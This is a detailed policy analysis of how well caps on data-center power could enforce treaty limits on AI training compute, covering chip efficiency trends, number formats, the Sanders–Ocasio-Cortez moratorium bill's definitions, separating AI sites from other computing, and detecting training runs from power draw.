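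The 40 percent utilization is less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses the same value, which comes from a 2022 estimate. Total FLOP is proportional to utilization, so a developer who achieved only 30 percent would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The largest uncertainty is the number format. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and an H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If the site also used them, at equal utilization, it would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days without drawing any more power. A treaty that mentions FLOP therefore has to specify the number format.

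### The same site with current chips

Nvidia now sells a faster chip, Rubin, in racks of 72. Nvidia rates each chip at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, about four and nine times the speed of an H100. According to the trade site Hashrate Index, a rack draws about 190 kW in its economical setting and 230 kW at full performance. At full performance, that is 3.2 kW per chip, so 80 MW would run about 25,000 chips.

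In its specification, Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100 MW site but does not say whether the 100 MW includes cooling. Even if it doesn't, the chips fill 556 racks, which would need more than 100 MW in either setting, about 106 MW in the economical one and 128 MW at full performance. Nvidia assumes the site uses its power-management software, which keeps the chips from all drawing full power at once, so the site might never reach the combined top speed that Nvidia lists. The last row of the table is therefore best read as an upper limit.

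| 100 MW site | Chips | 16-bit operations in 90 days | 8-bit operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 63,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, racks at 230 kW | 25,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin, Nvidia's specification | 40,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

All the rows assume 40 percent utilization, which developers may not reach with new chips and 8-bit numbers. Even so, the same 100 MW could support anywhere from 1.9 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, depending on the chips and how the developer uses them.

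### Which training limits a power cap can enforce

Running the calculation backwards gives the smallest site that could complete a run of a given size in 90 days.

| Size of training run | H100, 16-bit | Rubin at 230 kW per rack, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.5 MW | 0.07 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 52 MW | 7 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 520 MW | 73 MW |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5,200 MW | 730 MW |

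A power cap cannot enforce a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer could exceed either with less power than a traditional data center uses. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP might have been enforceable when the H100 was the best chip on sale, but a developer can now exceed it with 7 MW of Rubin chips. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap of about 70 MW per site would still have some effect, but it would also restrict many sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The limit has to be around 10²⁸ FLOP before exceeding it takes an amount of power that few sites in the world have.

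These figures also assume that the developer finishes in 90 days. With a full year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need only 18 MW of Rubin chips. Developers have reasons to hurry, since a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Even so, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a finding that the ten largest training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025. A cap would push developers toward still longer runs.

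The parties should base the power cap on the most efficient chip on sale, whatever chips a site has now, because an inspector who knows only the site's megawatts has to assume that the owner could install that chip. A cap based on H100s would already allow several times the intended computing at a site that used the most efficient chips.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Estimates of how quickly chips become more efficient range from under 30 to 60 percent a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated 40 percent for leading chips, which doubles efficiency every two years. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 percent figure but also says that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which would be only 29 percent a year. On the same page, it gives the example of Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That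 is an increase of about 32 percent a year, closer to the lower rate.

Scher and Thiergart write that performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year and attribute the figure to Epoch AI. They may have mixed it up with performance per chip, which Epoch AI now says grows by that factor. Newer chips also draw more power, so performance per watt should grow more slowly.

For a cap on facility power, the efficiency of whole systems matters more than that of single chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* divided the 16-bit speed of leading AI systems by the peak power of their data centers and found that this ratio grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Almost all of the gain came from new chips. Better cooling and power equipment added less than 5 percent a year.

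| Estimate | Yearly growth | Compute from a frozen megawatt after five years | Yearly cut that holds compute constant | A 100 MW cap after five such cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 60% | 10.5 times | 37.5% | 9.5 MW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 40% | 5.4 times | 29% | 19 MW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 34% | 4.3 times | 25% | 23 MW |
| Epoch AI, doubling every 2.7 years | 29% | 3.6 times | 23% | 28 MW |

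Estimates of efficiency growth depend heavily on the number format. From the H100 of 2022 to Rubin, computing speed per watt of server power rose by only 13 to 18 percent a year on 16-bit numbers, depending on which figure for rack power one uses, and by 37 to 44 percent a year on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia has put most of its recent effort into the shorter formats, so a treaty that measured efficiency at 16 bits would miss most of the change.

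Even the lowest rate in the table is a serious problem for a long-lasting cap. At that rate, a site that needs 73 MW for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 20 MW in five years, roughly what a traditional data center uses. At 40 percent a year, it would need 14 MW. Limits on uranium enrichment have a similar problem when centrifuges improve.

### Why installed chips lag behind the best ones

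When a data center's power is capped, the owner has to replace old chips with new ones to get more computing, so the chips in use are always less efficient than the best ones on sale. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $23 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024. A year later, they spent $3.3 billion on those and more than $36 billion on two versions of the next generation. Buyers had switched almost completely to the newer chips, but owners still had about $125 billion worth of H100s and H200s bought from 2023 to 2025.

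Chips stay useful for years after their release. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. After that, developers can still use the chip to answer users' queries or run smaller experiments.

A rough calculation shows the size of the lag. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips amounted to just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that running all the chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW of facility power. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same chips, but together they suggest around 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A site with Rubin chips would have 1,700 to 2,200 per megawatt, depending on its overheads. If governments had frozen the world's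 AI power supply that January, owners could still have tripled or quadrupled their computing by replacing their chips with Rubin chips.

The lag between the best chips and those in use is therefore poor protection, because it delays growth in computing under the cap without slowing it. If chips in use are always two years behind and efficiency grows by 40 percent a year, they do about half as much computation per watt as the best chips, but their efficiency also grows by 40 percent a year. Computing under a new cap could at first grow even faster than chip efficiency, because operators could replace older chips with better ones already available.

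A cap would change how often owners upgrade, in two opposing ways. The world's AI chips are young now because companies keep adding so many. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total computing power grows at the same pace, around 60 percent of it is less than a year old. A cap on power would end most of that expansion, and the average chip would get older. But chipmakers would still have products to sell and AI companies would still have money to spend, and replacing old chips would be the only way left to increase computing power.

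The cost would not deter owners much. An owner who already has a site avoids the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for land, buildings and utilities, and pays only for servers and network equipment, at $26 billion per gigawatt. Refitting the 80 MW of IT power in the H100 example would therefore cost about $2.1 billion and raise its speed on 8-bit numbers by a factor of 3.5. Some older halls would need new plumbing first, since a Rubin rack is entirely liquid-cooled and many H100s are air-cooled. The refit need not change the grid connection or the metered power.

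Computing at Google's Omaha site is projected to grow faster than power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and computing by a factor of 4.5, so each megawatt would provide 2.7 times as much computing in about two years. That is faster than any trend in the table, but the projection depends on chips that Google has yet to install.

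### Shorter numbers and slower clocks

Part of the past growth in efficiency came from shorter number formats, and growth from this source may be nearly over. Developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits, and each halving has roughly doubled a chip's speed. Epoch AI thinks that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025, with little or no room for still shorter formats. If so, a forecast based on the past decade will be somewhat too high for the next one. In the short run, developers can still gain by using the formats their chips already support more fully. An H100 owner who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the site's speed without adding any hardware that an inspector could find.

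Operators can also get more computing from each watt by running more chips at a lower clock speed. The power a chip uses for switching rises with the clock speed and the square of the voltage, and a slower clock needs less voltage. If voltage fell in proportion to clock speed, slowing a chip by 10 percent would cut its switching power by 27 percent. The operator could then run 37 percent more chips and get 23 percent more computing from the same power supply. Real savings are smaller because chips need a minimum voltage to work, and the power used by memory and network equipment does not fall in the same way.

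Nvidia sells software that does something similar for a whole site. It reads the racks' power use, sets a limit for each chip and every few seconds moves unused power to the chips that need it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March Nvidia's claim that its design fits 30 percent more equipment into a site with a fixed power supply. Nvidia now projects up to 40 percent more Rubin chips and says that the method works for training as well as inference. These are a vendor's projections of the number of chips, and the gain in computing would be smaller if all the chips were busy at once.

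Under a power cap, operators would probably run chips more slowly than they do now to get more computation per watt. Chips cost so much that an owner normally wants each one to run fast, but buying extra chips and running them slowly becomes more attractive when the law limits power but not the number of chips. The gain would come only once, but a cap set without accounting for it could be too loose from the start.

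Peak speed also leaves out some of the improvement users get. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured with an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. A cap that held FLOP/s constant could still allow the number of agents to keep growing.

### Better algorithms

Algorithms improve faster than chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research that found slightly slower progress, with better algorithms equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months,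 or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

Efficiency gains from algorithms and chips multiply. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.4 times, the power needed for a given capability would fall by 76 percent a year. A 100 MW cap meant to hold capability constant would have to shrink to less than 80 kW in five years, about a third of the power one Rubin rack uses. Even the slower estimates, 2.5 and 1.34 times, would require cutting the cap by about 70 percent a year, and no government could run a power cap that way.

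These rates might not last under a cap. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a limit on computing could slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective. But Scher and Thiergart point out that AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves, which could speed it up. Nobody has measured either effect under a real limit. Policymakers can reasonably use a power cap to try to hold computing steady, but they should expect AI capability to keep rising.

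Software also changes how much useful work a chip does at the same nominal speed. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that performance per watt on one model, DeepSeek V4, improved up to fivefold in a month. New models often run inefficiently at first, so the figure is weak evidence of long-term trends, but it does show that a conversion that assumes fixed utilization can go out of date within weeks.

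### A cap that falls on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to write yearly reductions in the power cap into the agreement, for example 25 percent a year. As with the original cap, inspectors would check only megawatts, against a lower limit each year, and would not need to know anything about the chips at any site.

Negotiators would instead have to predict chip efficiency years in advance. Cutting the power limit by 25 percent a year would keep computing capacity steady if efficiency continued to grow at the rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If efficiency grew by 60 percent a year, capacity would reach 2.5 times its starting level after five years. If efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years, capacity would fall by about 14 percent over the same period. Efficiency also jumps when a new generation of chips arrives, so a smooth schedule would be too strict in some years and too loose in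 others. The parties could tie the cuts to the best chip on the market instead of a forecast, but they would then depend on published data sheets, and a state that designed chips for its own secret use would not publish data sheets for them.

The schedule would also be hard on owners. After five cuts of 25 percent, a 100 MW site could use only 24 MW, and most of its transformers and cooling plant would stand idle. An owner who kept the old chips would lose a quarter of the site's computing every year, so the rule would in effect force owners to upgrade. Countries that cannot buy or make the best chips would lose the most. This would add to the disadvantage China already has under an equal cap in gigawatts.

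### A cap weighted by chip efficiency

The parties could instead count a megawatt of efficient chips as more than a megawatt of old ones. Based on 8-bit performance, a megawatt of Rubin chips should count as about 3.5 megawatts of H100s. A site allowed 80 MW of H100s could run only about 23 MW of Rubin chips. Upgrading would save electricity without adding computing capacity, and the parties would not need any forecasts.

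The weighting turns the power cap into a limit on computing speed, because watts multiplied by FLOP/s per watt give FLOP/s. An inspector who knew how many chips of each model there were could add up their speeds without measuring power.

Knowing a site's power would still help an inspector who knew the chip models but had not counted the chips. The inspector could identify the models by checking a random sample of racks, then use the site's rated IT power to calculate a ceiling on its total speed. That ceiling would be too low if the sample missed a few racks of better chips. If a tenth of an H100 site's power secretly went to Rubin chips, the site would be about 25 percent faster than declared. If the hidden racks made up a tenth of all the racks, a random sample of 50 would miss them only about once in 200 times. But Rubin racks use far more power than older ones, so a tenth of the power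 would supply less than a tenth of the racks, and the inspector would need a larger sample to find them.

The parties would also have to agree on the weights. Epoch AI could not find the rated power of some Chinese chips or of Google's TPU v5p, so the parties would need laboratory tests or confidential data from the makers. Using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, would avoid arguments about number formats. By this measure, an H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, and a Rubin chip scores about nine times as much as an H100.

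### A ban on replacing chips

A ban on replacing chips would prevent new hardware from increasing the computing per megawatt. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also includes a ban on upgrades. Inspectors would need an inventory from the first day, with the model and serial number of every chip, and a way to detect changes between visits.

Measuring power would do little to reveal whether a data center has replaced its chips, because new chips can draw exactly as much power as the old ones. Occasional visits would not be enough either, because a technician can change a processor tray in a Rubin rack in about five minutes, according to Hashrate Index. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the existing chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Cameras at the loading docks could also record new chips coming in.

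A strict ban would have to make exceptions, because chips break. Owners could replace a broken chip with the same model while they could still find one, but by the end of 2025 buyers had almost stopped ordering H100s and H200s, spending only $0.6 billion on them in a quarter. The parties would have to stockpile spares, let sites shrink as chips failed, or allow a smaller number of newer chips with the same total speed. The last option would need the same weights as a weighted cap.

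The ban also doesn't cover new sites or unused capacity. An owner with a half-empty hall could fill it with the newest chips without replacing anything, so the parties would still need a limit on additions. A power cap helps limit additions even if some new chips are missing from the inventory, because the hall's power and cooling equipment can support only so much hardware.

### Periodic renegotiation

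Under the last remedy, the parties would meet every year or two to set a new level, and inspectors would check only megawatts between meetings. The parties would need to know roughly which chips each country has, but not where each one is. Sales records could supply much of this information. Epoch AI already estimates sales of each chip model from financial reports and company disclosures, though its analysis of purchases only runs through the end of 2025 because figures for later quarters were incomplete.

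*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a similar mechanism for legal thresholds in FLOP, which it treats as triggers for further scrutiny. Revising a power cap would be much harder, because lowering it forces owners to switch off machines they have paid for, while lowering a reporting threshold only requires more developers to file reports.

Delay would favor any party that wanted a looser limit. If chip efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the computing possible under a fixed power cap almost doubles in two years, so a party with good access to new chips could gain by prolonging the talks. The agreement could prevent this by scheduling a 25 percent cut to the cap that takes effect unless the parties agree otherwise. A party that thought the cut too harsh would then have to negotiate and present evidence about its chips.

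### What power adds once the chips are known

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips, because fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips, while hundreds of data centers are large enough to hold a useful number of them. Rising chip efficiency strengthens their argument each year, because a given amount of computing takes less power and becomes easier to hide. They also recommend monitoring data-center construction.

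A power cap would be useful alongside a limit on computing speed mainly because some chips are missing from the records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. A power limit at declared sites would make smuggled chips less useful, since a site already using its full supply could run them only by switching others off. The site could still replace worse chips with better ones, so the parties would have to base the limit on the best chip that a smuggler could get.

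## Separating AI from other computing on shared sites

The conversions from megawatts to compute assume that AI chips use all of a site's IT power, but many data centers also do a lot of other computing. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026) mentions email, video streaming, maps, online banking and messaging, and companies also rent servers and storage for their own records and software. Weather services and national laboratories run simulations on supercomputers, often with the same kinds of chips that AI developers buy. Cryptocurrency miners compete for new coins by repeating one calculation, and most of their chips can do nothing else.

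AI and other computing can share a grid connection. In a colocation building, a bank's servers may be one hall away from an AI company's and use the same transformers and cooling plant. The utility sends the landlord a single bill for the whole building.

### AI's share of the power

AI probably uses about 40 percent of data-center electricity in 2026, though nobody has metered its share. The share was 32 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's figures. The IEA classifies each whole facility as AI-focused or not, and Our World in Data warns that the distinction isn't always clear.

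The research firm Gartner counts servers instead. It estimates that AI-optimized servers use roughly 20 percent of data-center electricity in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026, with cooling counted separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. Gartner expects conventional servers and cooling to use about 195 TWh each in 2026. If these and AI servers account for all data-center electricity, AI servers will use about 175 TWh, or 47 percent of server electricity. Assigning AI the same share of cooling brings it to 47 percent of the total. The same calculation for 2025 gives 31 percent, so the two estimates for that year agree once AI's share of cooling is included.

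The IEA expects slower growth after 2025. It forecasts that AI-focused sites will reach 49 percent in 2030, and steady growth toward that would put them at about 35 percent in 2026. Any estimate between 35 and 47 percent is therefore defensible.

These estimates come from models. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* explains that the leading American estimate starts from equipment shipments and adds assumptions about utilization and PUE, and that the IEA extended this method to the world. There is even less evidence for single countries. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) cautions that its country data do not allow a separate estimate for AI. Negotiators who wanted to freeze each country's AI power at its present level would have no agreed baseline.

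AI's share of data-center electricity use also depends on whether cryptocurrency mines count as data centers. The IEA leaves them out. Our World in Data puts their consumption at 150 to 200 TWh a year, about as much as all AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Including them would cut AI's share for that year to less than a quarter.

### Capping everything or capping AI

A cap on all data-center power is simple to check, but it restricts hospitals, banks and streaming services along with AI, and it may not restrict AI much. Suppose a campus draws 300 MW and AI uses 100 MW of it. Under a 300 MW cap, the owner could move the other customers out and triple the AI load. AI developers have the money to outbid most other tenants, so some of this would surely happen. Worldwide, a freeze at the 2025 level would leave room for AI-focused consumption to triple by displacing other uses.

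The case for a total cap is stronger if the cap applies only to new capacity, as in the proposal on Continuations. According to the IEA, data-center electricity consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025 and AI-focused consumption by 50 percent, so AI accounted for nearly three quarters of the growth. Gartner estimates that consumption by conventional servers grew by less than 1 percent. A limit on new capacity would therefore fall mostly on AI, at least at first, although owners could still convert existing capacity to AI.

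A cap on AI power alone would spare a site's other users, but someone would have to decide what counts as AI, and operators would have an incentive to classify AI work as something else. The same Nvidia chip can train a language model, simulate the weather or render a film, so a hall correctly labeled "scientific computing" during an inspection could be used for AI afterward. Even people acting in good faith could disagree about search engines and advertising systems, which have used machine learning for years, often on the same hardware as chatbots. A treaty would have to specify whether they count.

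### When a mine becomes an AI site

A cryptocurrency mine can switch to AI computing without changing its grid connection. In June 2024, the American bitcoin miner Core Scientific announced 12-year contracts to refit sites it already owned and supply about 200 MW to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. By October the contracts covered about 500 MW. In 2025, the miner IREN set out to replace mining machines with Nvidia chips at its British Columbia sites, which total 160 MW. The same year, CoreWeave committed to all 800 MW approved for Helios, Galaxy Digital's former mine in West Texas, which had used only a fraction of that power for mining.

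A 100 MW mine has no useful AI computing at all. Fill it with H100s and it has about 63,000 of them. Under a cap on all data-center power that included mines, the site would count as 100 MW before and after. Under a cap on AI power, it would go from zero to 100 MW, and the connection agreement would give no sign of the change. If the cap covered data centers but followed the IEA in leaving out mines, 100 MW would appear in the national total that had been there all along. The world's mines average 17 to 23 GW, so this is a large reserve of power to leave outside a limit, even if many mines are poor sites for AI. (They also matter as a fast route to new capacity.)

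Electricity meters might help distinguish AI servers from cryptocurrency mining machines. Mining machines draw steady power, while the IEA reports that AI server loads repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. A meter that records hourly totals would not show these swings, and the batteries that operators install to protect the grid would smooth out much of the variation.

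### The test in the Moratorium Act

The most developed legal test for AI sites is in the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. The sponsors want to slow AI development itself, as Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) makes plain, so the bill is closer in purpose to an AI power cap than most local pauses are. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from March 2026, defines an AI data center in two alternative ways:

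- **Use.** The site is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- **Hardware.** The site has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and its design or equipment allows it either to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or to cool hardware with liquid. The liquid has to reach individual components or submerge the machines, so ordinary air conditioning with chilled water does not count.

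The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a US House bill from June, has the same test. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes sites that "use" high-performance racks or liquid cooling. The bill is stricter, because it would also cover an empty hall wired for dense racks.

Dense racks are a reasonable sign of AI. Chips that work on one model exchange data constantly, and short cables between them are fast and save power, so manufacturers pack as many chips as possible into one rack. The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers grew 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects another fourfold increase by 2027.

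AI racks use liquid cooling because of their high power density. If air warms by 12 °C as it passes through a rack, removing 20 kW of heat takes about 1.4 cubic meters of air per second, which fans can manage. A Rubin rack at 230 kW would need 16 cubic meters per second, a wind of nearly 50 km/h through the front of the cabinet. Less than 5 liters of water per second can remove the same heat with the same temperature rise.

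Applied to some invented sites, the two tests give different answers:

| Site | Use test | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|
| 19 MW, full of Rubin racks training a large model | caught | missed |
| 100 MW of H100s training a large model, air-cooled, in a building that can deliver at most 19 kW per rack | caught | missed |
| 30 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer for physics | missed, unless it also runs AI at scale | caught |
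| 100 MW bitcoin mine with its machines submerged in liquid | missed | caught |
| 30 MW rented building with one liquid-cooled hall | depends on the tenants | caught as a whole |
| 15 MW ordinary cloud site | missed, unless it runs AI at scale | missed |

The first row is a serious gap in any approach that relies on hardware alone. By the conversion for Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, 19 MW is enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 260 times the limit in the strictest treaty draft. The second row involves spreading the chips across more racks. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, and Nvidia sells an air-cooled server with eight of its later B200 chips that draws about 14 kW. Putting only one server in each rack would require a much bigger building and longer cables, but a developer that wanted to avoid the test could pay for both.

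The bill could also cover physics supercomputers such as El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. El Capitan is liquid-cooled and draws about 30 MW, and the bill has no exemption for government sites. Ordinary computing may also exceed the bill's limits. Forty servers of 500 W each make a 20 kW rack, so a landlord who wires a new hall with extra power capacity for future tenants could have it classified as an AI data center even if it runs no AI.

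The use test covers the AI sites that the hardware test misses, but it is vague. The bill defines neither "artificial intelligence models" nor "at scale", and it sets no minimum power for this test. A bank that checks millions of payments for fraud with a machine-learning model could plausibly qualify. An inspector would also need to know what the machines are running, which the hardware test was supposed to make unnecessary.

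The bill counts together everything on connected sites that one entity owns or operates, whether the site has one occupant or several. Taken literally, this rule means that a single liquid-cooled hall would make a 30 MW rented building an AI data center, and a bank renting space in the same building could not upgrade its servers. But the rule does stop a landlord from splitting a building on paper to get each part under 20 MW.

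A reporting bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán uses a simpler test, covering sites above 50 MW that house equipment for AI training, inference or deployment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). That test may be adequate for an annual environmental report, but a cap based on it would miss every AI site of 50 MW or less and leave operators arguing about which equipment is for AI.

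### Why the bill also bars upgrades

The moratorium forbids "construction or upgrading" of new and existing AI data centers. The bill does not define "upgrading", but without a ban on it, owners could still increase AI compute substantially by swapping old chips for more efficient ones or clearing out ordinary servers to make room for AI.

It is less clear how well the ban would handle mines. A mine that already had liquid cooling and more than 20 MW would count as an AI data center, so its owner could not upgrade it. An air-cooled mine would probably fall outside the definition until it was converted. Its owner might argue that putting new machines into an old building is neither construction nor the upgrading of an AI data center, but a court could easily disagree. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so it is also unclear whether an owner may replace a broken chip with a newer one.

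Some data centers can switch to AI work without any construction. A company that owns a hall of Nvidia chips and rents them out for film rendering could immediately start training a model on them. The bill restricts what owners build and install, and they may continue to run any workload at existing sites.

The Secretary of Energy could enforce the bill by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. Quarterly public reports would give each AI site's energy use but would not have to divide it between AI and other work. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws, so American officials would have to judge what a building abroad was for.

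Both versions of the moratorium bill still appeared to be in committee in early December 2026. Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, and it went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee (US Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442 on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). At the end of August, LegiScan showed no action on either bill beyond the committee referrals (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). House Democrats and members-elect were still calling for its passage at a press conference on November 17 (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

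An Associated Press report in March, carried by PBS News as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to advance. The midterm elections have improved its chances somewhat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats a majority of at least 259–173 in the next House and 56–44 in the next Senate. But bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. In the Senate they would usually need 60 votes to end debate, and President Trump could veto whatever passed.

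### Meters, floor plans and dedicated sites

The parties could meter a site's AI halls separately instead of classifying the whole site. Servers often have two power supplies on separate feeds, so each AI hall would need a meter on every feed. The halls usually share a cooling plant, so the parties would also have to divide its electricity use among them. They could do this by measuring the flow and temperature of the water that leaves each hall. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so these measurements would also help check the electricity meters.

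Hall meters measure how much power the declared AI halls draw, but they don't show what equipment is in the other halls. On a campus with 100 MW of IT power in AI halls and 140 MW elsewhere, using a tenth of the other halls' power for undeclared H100s would support about 11,000 extra chips while the AI hall meters showed full compliance.

To help separate AI from other computing, the operator could declare a floor plan showing which halls hold AI chips, how much power each hall can take and how it is cooled, and announce changes in advance. Inspectors could compare the plan with the electrical drawings and visit any hall at short notice. Dense racks and liquid cooling would be more useful criteria here than in the Moratorium Act, because a hall would have to lack both to count as ordinary. An operator could still cheat, since even a rack limited to 10 kW can run seven H100s. Inspectors would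 therefore have to open some racks, and other tenants may object to having their servers inspected.

The simplest arrangement is to require large numbers of AI chips to be housed at dedicated sites. All the power supplied to such a site can then be counted as AI power, so one set of meters at the boundary is enough for the declared chips. Of the eight treaty plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes consolidating chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that an operator can cut power to all the chips at such a facility from a single point. On a shared site, doing this would also cut power to other users, such as a bank.

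The biggest AI developers would lose little from a rule requiring them to separate AI from other computing. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of "AI factories", data centers designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, so much of the industry is already moving toward separation for its own reasons. Cloud companies would find it harder, because many customers want AI chips close to the data they already store, and an AI cluster also needs ordinary processors and storage. The rule would have to allow that supporting equipment and exempt small clusters, such as a university's. Each exemption would need a limit on the number of chips, so inspectors would still have to count them.

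## Why a power cap cannot single out frontier training

The treaty drafts mostly target the training of very large models. A power cap lets the operator decide how much of the power goes to training, even at a site that holds only AI chips, so inspectors would need other evidence of what the site is doing.

### The same chips do both jobs

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips that can run either training or inference. Meta planned the power supply for pretraining, the long first stage of training, because it draws more power than any other job, so the same supply is enough for all the others.

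To switch chips from serving users to training, an operator stops sending them queries, loads the training software and data, and starts the run. The racks and transformers don't change, and neither does any capacity figure that a cap could use. Capacity can also move between companies. For example, SpaceX now rents part of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

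The main physical difference between training and inference data centers is the network, because training involves far more traffic between chips. At one site, Meta gave each chip twice the network speed of Nvidia's reference design because it expected the site to become part of a 1 GW cluster. A data center built only for inference could use a slower network, but it would then train large models less efficiently. It is therefore easier to switch capacity from training to inference than the reverse. An operator who expected a cap would have good reason to buy the faster network from the start.

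The size of a site is another weak clue to whether it is used for frontier training. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper that asks the US government to speed up permits, explains that frontier training needs a great deal of power in a few places, while inference suits smaller data centers near users, who notice delays. A limit per site would therefore restrict training somewhat more than inference. But an extra fraction of a second hardly matters to someone whose coding agent works for an hour, so very large sites can serve users too. Developers can also split a training run across sites.

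### Power draw over seconds and hours

The pattern of a data center's power draw over time is better evidence of training than its power capacity. Training runs in short steps called iterations. All the chips compute, exchange results and start the next iteration together. Chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute and much less while they wait for the exchange.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on H100 racks in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, or one swing every third of a second to five seconds. Because the chips work in step, their swings add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, puts the drop in an H100's power draw at 80 percent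 within milliseconds. At 700 W per chip, the draw of 50,000 H100s would drop by 28 MW at once.

Hourly readings do not show these swings. In them, training resembles a large, fairly steady industrial load that can last for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems. Inference load varies at random as queries arrive and also follows its users' day, so a service with most of its users in one region gets busy in the morning and quiet at night. Inference servers also rarely peak together. In an earlier study of cloud data centers, cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), training left only about 3 percent of the power supply to spare, while inference left about 21 percent.

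Hourly power readings are an unreliable way to tell training from serving users. Training tends to draw steady power, while serving usually follows a daily rhythm. But a service with users on every continent has a flatter curve, and an operator can fill quiet nights with experiments or large batches of non-urgent queries. The one-second cycle in power draw is a better sign of training.

### Two studies of the training signal

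Two recent studies tried to recognize training from power draw alone, one at a single chip and the other at the meter of a whole facility.

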